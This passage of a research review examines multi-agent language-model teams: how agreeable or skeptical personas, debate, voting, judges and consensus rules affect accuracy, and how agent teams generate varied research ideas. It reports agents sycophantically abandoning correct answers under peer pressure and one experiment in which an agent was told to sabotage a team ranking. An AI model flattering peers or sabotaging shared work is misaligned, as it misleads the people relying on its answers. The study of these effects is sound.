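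Yao and colleagues ran five-round debates with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B and tried every combination of levels. This meant 45 pairs for two copies of one model and 81 pairs for one agent of each model.

| Two agents, common-sense questions | No agreeableness prompt | Worst pair | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Qwen | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| Qwen and Llama | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% |

Very agreeable pairs generally did badly, and the worst Qwen pair was two peacemakers. Agreeableness mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst combinations of Qwen and Llama differed by up to 5.9 points.

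Yao and colleagues recommend mixing a peacemaker with a troublemaker. They argue that two peacemakers settle too soon, while a mixed pair keeps some disagreement and has one member who can still accept a correction. Many of their best combinations fit this advice, but the best pairing of Qwen with Llama on common-sense questions was two troublemakers. The gains were also small. The best Qwen pair beat the pair without special prompts by a quarter of a point, a gap that chance alone could produce when a designer picks the best of 45 results on the same questions. A single Qwen agent scored 85.5%, higher than any of these pairs.

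The stubborn-agent example suggests why mixing helped copies of one model so little. If a peacemaker always gives way to a troublemaker, the pair ends with the troublemaker's answer, which is about as good as either agent's answer alone. With different models, making the more accurate one the troublemaker should help, but the designer then needs to know in advance which model is better on that kind of question.

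Two of the study's measures may overstate the harm of agreeableness. Yao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between how often agents abandoned a correct position and how sycophantic another model judged them to be. Both measures rise when an agent adopts another agent's answer, so some of the correlation is built in. Their "disagreement collapse rate" also counts every debate that starts with at least one right answer and doesn't end with every agent right. A debate between two troublemakers who never settle their dispute therefore counts as a collapse, even though they still disagree.

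### Ways to protect disagreement

The easiest safeguard is to have all the agents answer before they read anything, and to keep those answers. Standard debate begins with independent answers but usually discards them. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, where an immediate vote beat debate, the debating teams' average accuracy fell from 71.5% after two rounds to 69.5% after three and 69.1% after five. Stopping early therefore helps, but it can't prevent most of the losses if they happen in the first round of discussion. In the debates Li and colleagues studied, 59% of the lost majorities first broke in that round.

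Choi and colleagues also tested teams with personas for different occupations. On grade-school math, a team that included a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist scored 93.7% with an immediate vote, 80.3% after two rounds of debate and 74.3% after five. On medical questions, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored slightly higher after two rounds of debate (84.2%) than with a vote (82.4%). The personas differ in expertise rather than temperament, but the math result shows that discussion can make a varied team much less accurate.

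In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve both the start of a debate and the way agents respond to one another. They drew ten responses from one model and started the debate with five of them, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. With Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised the share of debates that started with at least one right answer from 79% to 91%.

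To improve the responses, Zhu and colleagues trained agents to give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10 and to take one another's scores into account. The training rewarded high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. In the urn model, this means an agent adds larger balls for confident answers. Suppose right answers carry an average weight of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.4. The urn with six right balls out of ten gains 2.4 units for the right answer and 0.8 for wrong ones, so the right share rises from 60% to 64%. Zhu and colleagues prove that expected belief in the right answer rises whenever confidence correlates positively with correctness.

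The table gives the average of their results on six benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with diverse starting answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Both changes more than offset the harm from ordinary debate, but they beat a vote by only 0.6 to 2.4 points. That comparison also favors debate, because the diverse teams drew ten initial answers and then debated for several rounds, and the confident agents had extra training. A fairer control is a team with diverse starting answers and similar training but no reward for accurate confidence, which averaged 74.0% with Qwen and 70.0% with Llama. Calibrated confidence added about two points for one model and one for the other. Diverse starting answers included the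 right answer much more often than they led the team to choose it.

Telling agents to be independent has a more mixed effect. Hao and colleagues gave this instruction to the 20% of agents most likely to adopt another agent's answer. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. When they used the answer key to select agents that were right but likely to give way, the instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points. Independence is valuable for agents that are right, but a designer usually can't tell which ones are.

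Hiding agents' identities is another proposal, which Hao and colleagues cite from later work by Choi, Zhu and Li. An agent that can't tell who gave which answer can't defer to a colleague's name or role, but it can still see how many colleagues disagree. GPT-4o gave up some correct answers even when the majority against it was anonymous. Anonymity should therefore reduce deference to a particular colleague more than it reduces conformity to a majority.

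### Devil's advocates among agents

Assigned dissent might protect a team if it gave other agents a reason to speak up. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, studied agents that disagree with the team but don't show it. In their model, discussion can overturn a wrong majority only if agents withhold their dissent less often than a critical rate:

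*c** = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

Here *γ* is the net rate at which discussion corrects agents, and *a* is the rate at which agents adopt stated answers as their own. If *γ* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.3, the critical rate is 25%. An agent that hides its disagreement more often than that helps keep a wrong majority in place, however good its private answer is.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates from conversation logs, including logs of hidden-profile problems, where each agent has facts that the others lack. Teams gained less from discussion when their agents withheld more dissent, and telling agents not to withhold it increased the gain. Unlike a devil's advocate prompt, this instruction asks an agent to voice a disagreement it already has, so the resulting behavior is closer to authentic dissent.

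Agents told to object whether or not they disagree have performed worse. In Zhang and colleagues' retest, the angel and devil system never significantly beat a single agent, and the opposed roles in Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment left almost half of the claims undecided. Neither experiment tested the effect of adding a devil's advocate to an otherwise identical team, but they offer little evidence that assigned dissent corrects errors.

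A designer can get some of the benefit of authentic dissent by saving each agent's first answer and comparing it with what the agent says in discussion. If one agent in five started with a different answer, the program can ask that agent to defend that answer before the others revise theirs. This doesn't help when all five started with the same answer, because there is no authentic dissent to bring out.

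## Turning disagreement into a verdict

If the skeptic and the enthusiast still disagree when the discussion ends, the team needs a decision rule. The fourth premise is that some rule can turn their disagreement into a better verdict than either would have reached alone. Designers mostly choose among six:

- *Majority vote*: the team reports the answer that most members gave.
- *Unanimity*: the team accepts a claim only if every member accepts it.
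- *Veto*: one chosen member can block a claim that the others accept. The skeptic in Ji's panel had this power only when there was no majority.
- *Judge*: a separate agent reads the members' answers and picks one.
- *Synthesis*: an agent writes a new answer that blends the members' answers.
- *Reporting the spread*: the team publishes its whole range of results without a verdict.

### What a false finding costs

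Suppose an enthusiast and a skeptic both screen the same 100 candidate findings, of which 20 are true. The enthusiast accepts 90% of the true findings and 40% of the false ones, while the skeptic accepts 60% of the true findings and 10% of the false ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent given the truth, so once we know whether a finding is true, the enthusiast's verdict doesn't help predict the skeptic's.

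If the team requires both agents to accept, it gets 0.9 × 0.6 × 20 = 10.8 true findings and 0.4 × 0.1 × 80 = 3.2 false ones on average. If it accepts whatever either agent accepts, it gets 19.2 true findings and 36.8 false ones. In the last three columns, each rule gains one point for every true finding and loses *c* points for every false one.

| Rule | True | False | Score, *c* = 0.1 | Score, *c* = 1 | Score, *c* = 3 |
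|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either accepts | 19.2 | 36.8 | 15.5 | −17.6 | −91.2 |
| Enthusiast alone | 18 | 32 | 14.8 | −14.0 | −78.0 |
| Skeptic alone | 12 | 8 | 11.2 | 4.0 | −12.0 |
| Both accept | 10.8 | 3.2 | 10.5 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

With these numbers, all four rules score the same when the harm from a false finding is a quarter of the value of a true one. If the harm is less than that, accepting either agent's findings is best, and if it is more, requiring both agents to agree is best. Once the harm exceeds about 3.4 times the value of a true finding, the team should accept nothing. A laboratory looking for inexpensive leads and a company choosing a drug for a large trial should therefore combine the same two agents' findings differently.

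The benefit depends on the two agents judging independently. If the enthusiast accepts everything the skeptic accepts, requiring both to accept a finding gives 12 true findings and 8 false ones, the same as the skeptic alone. Requiring only one of them to accept it gives the same results as the enthusiast alone. No rule for combining their verdicts can then do better than choosing one of the two agents. Two copies of the same model are close to this case if their prompts only shift their thresholds for accepting a finding.

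A designer can also make a uniform team more or less skeptical by changing how many votes it requires to flag an item. In *The More the Better?*, Liu (2026) had models check 300 synthetic credit memos against six requirements each. The program that generated the memos also planted the defects, so Liu could count misses and false alarms exactly. A single review by Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 82.5% of the defects and raised false alarms on 1.3% of the sound items. Those figures changed to 84.3% and 0.3% when two of three repeated reviews had to flag an item, and to 92.9% and 2.9% when one flag was enough.

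Liu then calculated which rule's errors would do the least harm if only 2% of items had a defect. Requiring two flags was best as long as a missed defect was less than about 15 to 55 times as harmful as a false alarm, with the threshold depending on the model. Above that threshold, acting on any single flag was best. A team that divided the requirements among three agents was never the best choice. Its agents had different tasks rather than different temperaments, but a designer who adds a skeptic should likewise compare it with a stricter or looser vote among identical agents.

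### When the right answer is in the minority

A vote can't select a right answer that few agents give, but a judge might. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), who did not create the skeptic's panel, applied several selection rules to the same stored answers. They drew 81,390 sets of eight answers from repeated runs of one model on multiple-choice questions. Each prompt suggested a different option to consider, which probably made the answers more varied than ordinary repeated samples.

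The majority answer was right 63.8% of the time, and a judge's first choice 69.0%. The best rules combined the two and were right about 70.9% of the time. They gave each answer more weight the higher the judge ranked it, then added up the weights of matching answers. For example, if four ranked answers had weights of 16, 9, 4 and 1, a lone answer in first place would beat three copies of another answer by 16 to 14.

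The judge helped most on questions where between 12.5% and 62.5% of the model's answers were right. On these, the judge's first choice beat the vote by 7.9 points. Where the model was usually right, it did 3.2 points worse than the vote. The judge's advantage also shrank as the sets of answers grew, from 13.5 points with two answers to zero with sixteen. On the questions with the fewest right answers, the judge was more likely to rank a wrong answer above a right one than the reverse.

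Discussion didn't solve the problem either. In a separate test on medical questions, five agents answered, read one another's answers and revised their own, and then a judge chose the final answer. When the most common first answer was wrong but at least one agent had started with the right one, the system still gave that wrong answer 73% of the time.

### The selection bottleneck

How good does the judge have to be? Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, describe a "selection bottleneck": a diverse team produces better answers than a uniform one only if something can pick them out. Let *M* be the average quality of the diverse team's answers and *O* the expected quality of its best answer. A selector of quality *s* delivers

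*M* + *s*(*O* − *M*)

A random choice has *s* = 0, and a perfect one has *s* = 1. If a uniform team delivers quality *U*, somewhere between *M* and *O*, the diverse team does better only when *s* exceeds

*s** = (*U* − *M*)/(*O* − *M*)

If the uniform team scores 70, and the diverse team's answers average 60 with a best answer of 80, the diverse team wins only if its selector chooses answers that average above 70. That is more than half of the way from the team's average to its best answer. If contrasting personas make the agents worse on average, as they did in the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, the selector has to be better. With an average of 50 and the same best answer, it must get more than two-thirds of the way.

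Maryanskyy and colleagues tested the idea on 42 open-ended tasks, such as debugging code and writing policy advice. Judges compared each team's output with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 50% means the team was no better than one Opus agent.

| Team | Decision rule | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Haiku | Judges | 92.9% | 72.6% |
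| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Members vote for the best answer | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Synthesis | 17.9% | 31.2% |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges | 51.2% | 50.0% |

The original judges had also chosen the winning answers in the teams that used judges, so their scores partly reflected their own preferences. With independent judges, the lead over a single Opus agent shrank by about half for the diverse team with Haiku and by almost two-thirds for the one with GPT-5.4. Synthesis did badly with both sets of judges, and part of the reason may be that Claude Sonnet, a smaller model than Opus, wrote the blended answers.

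These teams mixed models rather than temperaments. The comparison with three copies of Opus may also make uniform teams look worse than they are. The theory assumes that repeated answers from one model are too alike for a selector to improve on, and consistent with this, the independent judges called every comparison involving the Opus copies a tie. But in the study by Ji and colleagues, a judge choosing among repeated answers from one model beat the vote by five points, so a good selector can also help a uniform team on questions with a right answer.

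### Compromise with an expert

Teams that reach a verdict by discussion often produce a kind of unplanned synthesis. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave teams of four agents exercises that psychologists use with people. In one, a team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon, and is scored on how far its ranking is from NASA's. One agent received the official reasoning about every item, which made it the expert.

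After four rounds of discussion, the team's ranking had 79% more error than the expert's. Telling the team who the expert was didn't help (82%). In a similar exercise about a fire on a yacht, the excess error was 56% without this information and 59% with it. In a hidden-profile exercise about choosing a student president, the excess error fell from 99% without the information to 74% with it. According to research cited by Pappu and colleagues, human groups usually match their expert once they know who it is.

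In the transcripts, the agents compromised between their positions. In one Moon discussion, the expert explained why a portable heater didn't deserve a higher place, and a colleague proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more had larger errors relative to their expert (a correlation of 0.55 on the Moon task and 0.69 on the student election), while teams that deferred to the expert did better. Larger teams diluted the expert's knowledge further. Compromising also helped when one agent had instructions to sabotage the ranking, as the team's result barely suffered.

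These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are far behind current models. Pappu and colleagues also tested stronger models on five academic benchmarks. They report that teams that didn't know who the expert was fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of a ceiling that counts a question as solved if any member had it right. Teams that knew which member was best on each question beat the best single model on four benchmarks and came within half a point of it on the fifth. The experimenters used the answer key to identify that member, so a real team wouldn't have this information.

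A skeptic and an enthusiast who compromise are likely to call a finding promising but unproven. They could agree to say that about almost any finding, so readers learn little about the evidence from it.

### Voting or agreeing

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven ways for three agents to decide. Under the three consensus rules, the agents talked until more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them agreed. Under the four voting rules, they talked for three rounds and then voted by choosing one answer, ranking the answers, dividing 25 points among them or approving as many as they liked. All the agents ran on Llama 3 8B and had expert personas suited to the task. The voting column leaves out approval voting.

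| Task | Single agent, reasoning step by step | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (specialist science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multistep reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

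Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge questions and voting for reasoning. Consensus gained one to five points on knowledge questions. Voting did better on two of the three reasoning tasks and tied with consensus on StrategyQA. Teams averaged 3.4 rounds of discussion under voting and 1.4 under consensus, so the decision rule may not explain the whole gap. A team that finds it hard to agree on an answer is less likely to invent one, and on reading questions that the text couldn't answer, consensus did better than voting and unanimity did best.

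Approval voting failed because agents often approved every answer, and 59% of the discussions ended without a decision. A designer has to plan for such deadlocks, which are more likely in a team built to disagree. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes voting rules that adopt the first agent's solution if the team runs out of rounds. In a mixed team, the outcome of the hardest cases would then depend on the temperament of whichever agent happened to come first.

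### Disagreement as a warning

A team can postpone its verdict on findings that its agents disagree about. In the example with 100 findings and independent errors, 77% of the findings that both agents accept are true, compared with 2% of those that both reject. They disagree about 42 findings, of which 20% are true, the same share as among all 100. If the team ran a perfectly reliable test on each of those 42 before deciding, it would accept 19.2 true findings and 3.2 false ones. That is as many true findings as it would get by accepting everything either agent accepts, and as few false ones as it would get by requiring both to agree, but it takes 42 tests.

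Jiang (2026), in *DISCOUQ*, studied how well disagreement predicts mistakes. Five copies of Qwen3.5-27B answered 2,750 questions separately, in roles that included a devil's advocate, an intuitive responder and a systematic verifier. They disagreed on 59% of the questions. The size of the majority alone helped predict whether its answer was wrong. When a question the majority got right was compared with one it got wrong, the correct majority was larger about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%.

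For each disagreement, Jiang then had the model describe how much evidence the two sides shared, whether the minority had raised anything new, how strong its argument was, and where their reasoning diverged. A simple statistical model used these descriptions to estimate the chance that the majority was right, which raised the 77% to 80%. The practical gain could be larger. A system that answered only when confident enough could answer 66% of MMLU questions with at least 95% accuracy, compared with 40% when it relied on the vote count.

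Majorities were more reliable when both sides used the same evidence and differed only in their conclusions. On closely split StrategyQA questions, the majority was right 60% of the time in such cases and 25% of the time when the sides shared little evidence, although the second figure comes from only eight questions. Majority vote is a poor way to settle a disagreement when the minority has found different evidence.

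Disagreement gives the weakest warning when every agent makes the same mistake. On unanimous StrategyQA answers, Jiang's method distinguished right from wrong only 59% of the time. More disagreement doesn't necessarily give a better warning. When Jiang replaced two of the five agents with a Llama model, the team disagreed less often, but on one benchmark the vote count became better at identifying errors (88%, up from 80%). The study didn't test a team of five agents with identical prompts, so it can't show whether the contrasting roles improved the warning.

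### Mapping the defensible answers

Many research questions have no answer key, and a further test may be impossible because the data already exist. The team can then report how far the result depends on the analyst's choices. This is how Miao and colleagues propose to use their opposed personas. Their *m-value* (short for "multiverse value") measures how unusual a reported result is among the defensible analyses of the same data. If *T* is the result of a randomly chosen defensible analysis and *t* is the reported result,

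*m* = 2 × the smaller of Pr(*T* ≤ *t*) and Pr(*T* ≥ *t*)

Suppose 20 of 1,000 defensible analyses give an estimate at least as high as the reported one. The m-value is then 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. It reflects how the result would vary if researchers analyzed the same data differently, whereas a p-value reflects how it would vary if they repeated the same analysis on new data.

Miao and colleagues estimate the uncertainty created by the choice of method with a procedure they call *Agentic Bootstrap*, which treats the acceptable analyses from their opposed and neutral agents as a sample of all the defensible ones. For the immigration question, the 4,392 analyses came from 60 runs and cost about $100. The middle 95% of results ran from strongly significant negative effects to significant positive ones. In effect size, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single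 analysis, so the choice of method created more uncertainty than the limited sample did.

Miao and colleagues then placed 897 estimates from 42 human teams on this map. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the estimates had been typical of the agents' analyses. Among the statistically significant estimates, the share was 40%. Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with selective reporting. Another possible reason is that the agents' map was incomplete, since about a fifth of the human estimates used types of statistical model that the agents never tried.

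A small m-value doesn't mean that a result is wrong, because a better method that few analysts use would also get one. The value also depends on the personas and model used to make the map. More extreme personas would probably widen the range and make an extreme claim look ordinary. Changing the model made little difference in this case. With a map made by GPT-5.4, 93% of the human estimates stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold.

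### Peer review and imitation

Agents can also produce a wide range of analyses without being assigned beliefs. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the American stock market. The agents tested six hypotheses, including whether trading volume had changed. Those that measured volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variation in their answers about volume.

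Gao and Xiao then tried two ways of getting the agents to agree. In the first, each agent revised its work after a written AI peer review. Although 42% changed what they measured, the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. On volume, 41% of the agents moved toward the group's median and 40% moved away.

Next, the agents saw the five top-rated reports and revised again. Among agents that converged on the same type of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%. But they seem to have been imitating the reports rather than resolving the dispute. On volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Dollars and shares measure different things, so even if the whole team had agreed on one, it would only have hidden the choice from its readers.

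The agents also shared blind spots. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the relative-change approach that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study of similar questions. The instructions may have encouraged this by asking for an average yearly change.

Because so many agents had rediscovered the same options, Gao and Xiao instead divided the work among four agents, a method they call *agentic multiverse analysis*. One agent lists the possible choices in a published study, another rules out the invalid ones before seeing any results, a third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the code. The output shows how often the study's conclusion holds and which choices overturn it. The agents differ in task rather than temperament, although the one that rules out invalid choices does much of what a methodologist would.

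Gao and Xiao applied the method to ten published studies, at a cost of $28 to $96 per study. For one study, all 216 analyses found an effect in the published direction, though the typical effect was about half as large as reported. For two others, no analysis found a statistically significant effect in the published direction.

When a model from another company repeated the whole process, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten. Three of the four disagreements were about which significance test to use. The fourth arose because the second model never considered adjusting for a trend that differed between the groups, so it found that the study's conclusion held in 46% of analyses, compared with 10% in the original assessment. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists of choices from several models. Opposed personas might also lengthen the lists, since Miao and colleagues' agents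 spent time on options that the other side neglected, but neither study tested whether such personas add more than a second model would.

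## Generating research ideas with mixed temperaments

Mixed teams have done badly mostly on tests with one right answer. A team generating research ideas can instead keep everything its members propose, so an unusual idea doesn't have to win a vote, and a wrong idea wastes only the time spent testing it.

If a laboratory tests ten unrelated ideas, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65%. If the ten are instead five versions each of two ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the chance is 19%. Ten unrelated ideas would beat the repetitive list as long as each had more than about a 2% chance of working. A varied list can therefore be better even when its individual ideas are much weaker, which ought to favor a team with contrasting temperaments.

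### Counting distinct ideas

Researchers measure variety by turning each idea into a vector and comparing the vectors' directions, as Ferreira and colleagues did with personas. The simplest measure is the share of non-duplicates, which is the fraction of ideas left after a program removes those too similar to others, for instance those with a similarity above 0.8. Near the cutoff, a tiny difference in similarity determines whether two ideas count as one or two.

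The *Vendi score* avoids the cutoff. It is an effective number of distinct ideas, much like the effective number of independent agents. For *n* ideas, the program arranges all the similarities in a grid, divides each by *n* and calculates the grid's eigenvalues, *λᵢ*. These are shares that add up to 1, and they describe how evenly the ideas spread over independent directions. The score is

exp(−Σ *λᵢ* ln *λᵢ*)

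A set of ten identical ideas scores 1, and a set of ten completely unrelated ideas scores 10. For two ideas with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2, so the score is 1.22 when *s* is 0.9 and 1.96 when *s* is 0.2.

Neither measure depends on whether the ideas are true, useful or sensible. Ten unrelated, nonsensical ideas would get the maximum score of 10. The measures can also miss important scientific differences. For example, "the drug shortens the illness" and "the drug does not shorten the illness" share most of their words and may get similar vectors, although only one can be true.

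### Students, experts and leaders

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of AI agents write more than 10,000 research proposals. In the main comparison, three DeepSeek-V3 agents discussed one of 20 machine-learning topics for four rounds, then one of them wrote a proposal. Each type of group did this 50 times per topic. DeepSeek-V3 also graded 60 proposals from each type of group on a ten-point scale.

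| Group | Vendi score, all topics together | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three first-year doctoral students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| A senior leader directing two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| A senior, a mid-career and a first-year researcher | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| Three senior researchers without separate roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
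| Experts in AI, biology and medicine | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The students' Vendi score was 74% higher than the interdisciplinary experts', while their proposals scored only 0.62 points lower on overall quality. To check that the Vendi score matches what people mean by variety, Chen and colleagues asked five doctoral students in AI to compare pairs of proposal sets, and the score matched the majority judgment 87% of the time. The absolute scores are less meaningful because they depend on the model that produces the vectors. With a different model, the students' proposals scored 5.85 and the interdisciplinary experts' scored 3.62, though these were still the highest and lowest scores.

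These groups differ in seniority and field rather than temperament. The interdisciplinary group may have come last largely because of its setup rather than its members' expertise. It used the same three specialists for every topic, and the prompt for the final proposal told the AI researcher to fuse principles from biology and medicine. Words such as "multi-scale", "clinical" and "bio-inspired" recur in the titles of its proposals. A single proposal of this kind can look original, which would explain the group's high novelty score, even though the proposals resemble one another across a set of a thousand. When Chen and colleagues scored each topic separately and averaged the results, the students' lead over this group shrank to 25% (2.76 compared with 2.20).

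Adding agents to a group brought diminishing returns. Within a topic, groups of three scored 3.09 for variety and groups of seven scored 3.32, a gain of only 7% from more than twice as many agents. Each group wrote one proposal, so dividing the same number of agents into groups of three instead of seven would produce more than twice as many proposals.

### Does interaction narrow the ideas?

On factual questions, agents that read one another's answers tend to converge. Chen and colleagues argue that a similar convergence narrows research ideas, and that it results from how the interaction is structured rather than from a limitation of the model. In groups with a leader, the leader assigned each collaborator a subject, and the collaborators rarely strayed from theirs. They opened with agreement, using phrases like "Building on", in about 61% of sessions, and with disagreement in fewer than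 1%.

Several checks support part of this argument. Groups with a leader produced less varied ideas within topics than groups of three senior researchers without one, at low, medium and high sampling temperatures. In groups without a leader, senior researchers' ideas were slightly more varied than juniors' (3.02 compared with 2.89), so a senior persona doesn't narrow ideas by itself. The same experiment varied the tone of the instructions, the closest any of these tests comes to varying appetite for exploration. Telling agents to explore freely, instead of giving them specific directions, made no significant difference.

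Using different models for the three agents (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4) raised the interdisciplinary group's score within topics from 2.20 to 2.94. It also raised the students' score across all 20 topics, from 2.76 to 3.40. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude, from a test on five topics, that different models help groups of experts, while groups of students are already as varied as they can be.

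Other results fit the argument less well. The interdisciplinary group had no leader, so hierarchy can't explain why it came last. When all topics are scored together, groups with a leader were more varied than the senior researchers without one, the reverse of the within-topic result. Two of the paper's tables also conflict, since they imply within-topic scores of 3.09 and 1.66 for what appears to be the same leaderless group.

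The advice to protect agents' independence also has limited support. Chen and colleagues had each agent write down its ideas before seeing anyone else's, a common remedy for groupthink in human teams. This made the start of the discussion more varied, but on all 20 topics the senior groups' final proposals were less varied than those of groups that could see everything from the start (2.67 compared with 3.13 overall). For the students it made almost no difference. A group's setup clearly affects the variety of its ideas, but these experiments don't establish which feature of the setup is responsible.

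### A persona for the proposer or the critic

A team could assign its unusual members to propose ideas or to criticize them. Ueda, Hirota and colleagues tested both arrangements in *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025). They adapted a procedure from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), in which expert reviewers rated AI-generated ideas 0.94 points more novel than human researchers' ideas, with no significant difference in feasibility.

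In the new experiment, GPT-4o-mini proposed ideas about AI, criticized them and revised them. Either the proposer or the critic could have a persona, such as an AI researcher who specializes in physics or psychology. GPT-4 then compared the proposals with those of an ordinary agent that had criticized its own work. A score of 50% in the last column means the two did equally well.

| Setup | Ideas that were not duplicates | Share of the ten top-ranked proposals |
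|---|---|---|
| No criticism | 69% | Not tested |
| One round of self-criticism | 77% | Comparison group |
| Specialist critic | 76% | 55% |
| Specialist proposer | 81% | 45% |
| Three rounds of self-criticism | 85% | 52% |

The specialist proposer produced more varied ideas and the specialist critic slightly better ones, according to GPT-4. The gain in quality is uncertain, because 55% of the top-ten proposals across seven topics is about 39 out of 70, which chance could easily produce. Three rounds of ordinary self-criticism raised variety more than either persona did, though they took more computation. The personas were subject specialists, so they may have worked by bringing in different knowledge.

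### Choosing a set of personas

If one persona changes which ideas a model proposes, a designer might get more variety by choosing several personas that complement one another. *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing such a set from a pool of short descriptions of people.

One method chooses five personas that represent the pool, so that most people in it resemble one of the five. Another chooses the five whose two most similar members are as different as possible, which tends to pick out unusual people. At a distance where the representative set covered 90% of the pool, the unusual set covered 0.5%. Moon and colleagues also had a language model write new personas in an evolutionary search, keeping those that were far from the existing ones.

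On a set of open-ended requests, 50 responses from a model without personas had a Vendi score of 1.39. Random personas raised it to 2.17 and evolved ones to 2.81. In every matched comparison, a set of unusual personas produced more varied responses than a representative set. This is more encouraging than the result on factual questions, where Ferreira and colleagues found that personas whose descriptions differed more did not disagree more often. Open-ended requests give personas much more room to differ than questions with one right answer.

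A shared prompt that asks for creativity can increase the variety of ideas more than personas do. In a test that asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a tin can, the spread of responses was 1.42 without personas and 2.53 with evolved ones. A shared prompt that asked for creativity, without personas, raised it to about 5.2, and adding the evolved personas to that prompt raised it to 6.1. The average usefulness rating fell from 4.30 to 4.08 with personas alone and to 3.38 with the combination. A designer who wants more varied ideas should therefore first ask every agent for them, and then check what personas add. The test would need to be repeated on research ideas, which have to satisfy many more constraints than uses for a tin can.

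### Sixteen temperaments and a shared archive

In ASCollab, the system built by Liu and colleagues, a language model writes each agent's temperament profile, which takes a position on six scales:

- *Ideas*: refining existing ideas or generating new ones.
- *Collaboration*: working alone or with others.
- *Scope*: exploring broadly or studying one problem in depth.
- *Evaluation*: scrutinizing critically or engaging constructively.
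- *Literature*: relying on earlier research or on intuition.
- *Resources*: using as much as possible or working with little.

The idea and scope scales describe willingness to explore, and the evaluation scale is close to an acceptance threshold. None of the three sets a starting belief or a readiness to revise it.

Liu and colleagues ran 16 GPT-4o agents for 40 rounds. The agents explored data on kidney cancer, pancreatic cancer and a type of lymphoma, including gene activity, protein levels and patients' survival. Their only instruction was to find something new, well supported and scientifically important. Each agent wrote one report per round. Two other agents reviewed each report without knowing which agent wrote it, a separate agent compared related reports, and the best half went into a shared archive. Agents could search this archive and ask each other for help.

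In one case, an agent took a colleague's finding about ferroptosis, a form of cell death that depends on iron, and extended it to a group of three genes in kidney cancer. Other scientists independently published part of this finding after the model's training data ended. Another report proposed two targets for treating pancreatic cancer, and a 2025 paper confirmed a link between one of them and the disease. Other findings repeated what was already known. All of these findings still need laboratory tests.

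For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran their agents with the same computing budget but without the archive or the directory of colleagues, so the agents could neither collaborate nor read one another's work. An expert rated the top 25 findings from each version and gave the connected agents higher marks for novelty and quality. Almost half of the isolated agents' findings overlapped substantially, so the researchers had to filter out duplicates to get 25 different ones. The connected agents' top 25 had no duplicates and covered a wider range of genes.

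This comparison removed communication but kept the personas, so it can't show what the temperaments contributed. If anything, it suggests that different temperaments aren't enough to produce varied findings, because the isolated agents differed in temperament and expertise yet kept returning to the same few genes. They needed to know what their colleagues had already tried, much like the simulated scientists who spread out across a landscape by avoiding one another.

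The benefit of communication here doesn't necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues' argument that interaction narrows ideas. Their agents had to agree on one proposal, and the separate groups knew nothing of one another's work. ASCollab's agents each wrote their own report, and reviewers gave credit for originality, so an agent that read a colleague's work to find something new to do had a reason to choose a different direction.

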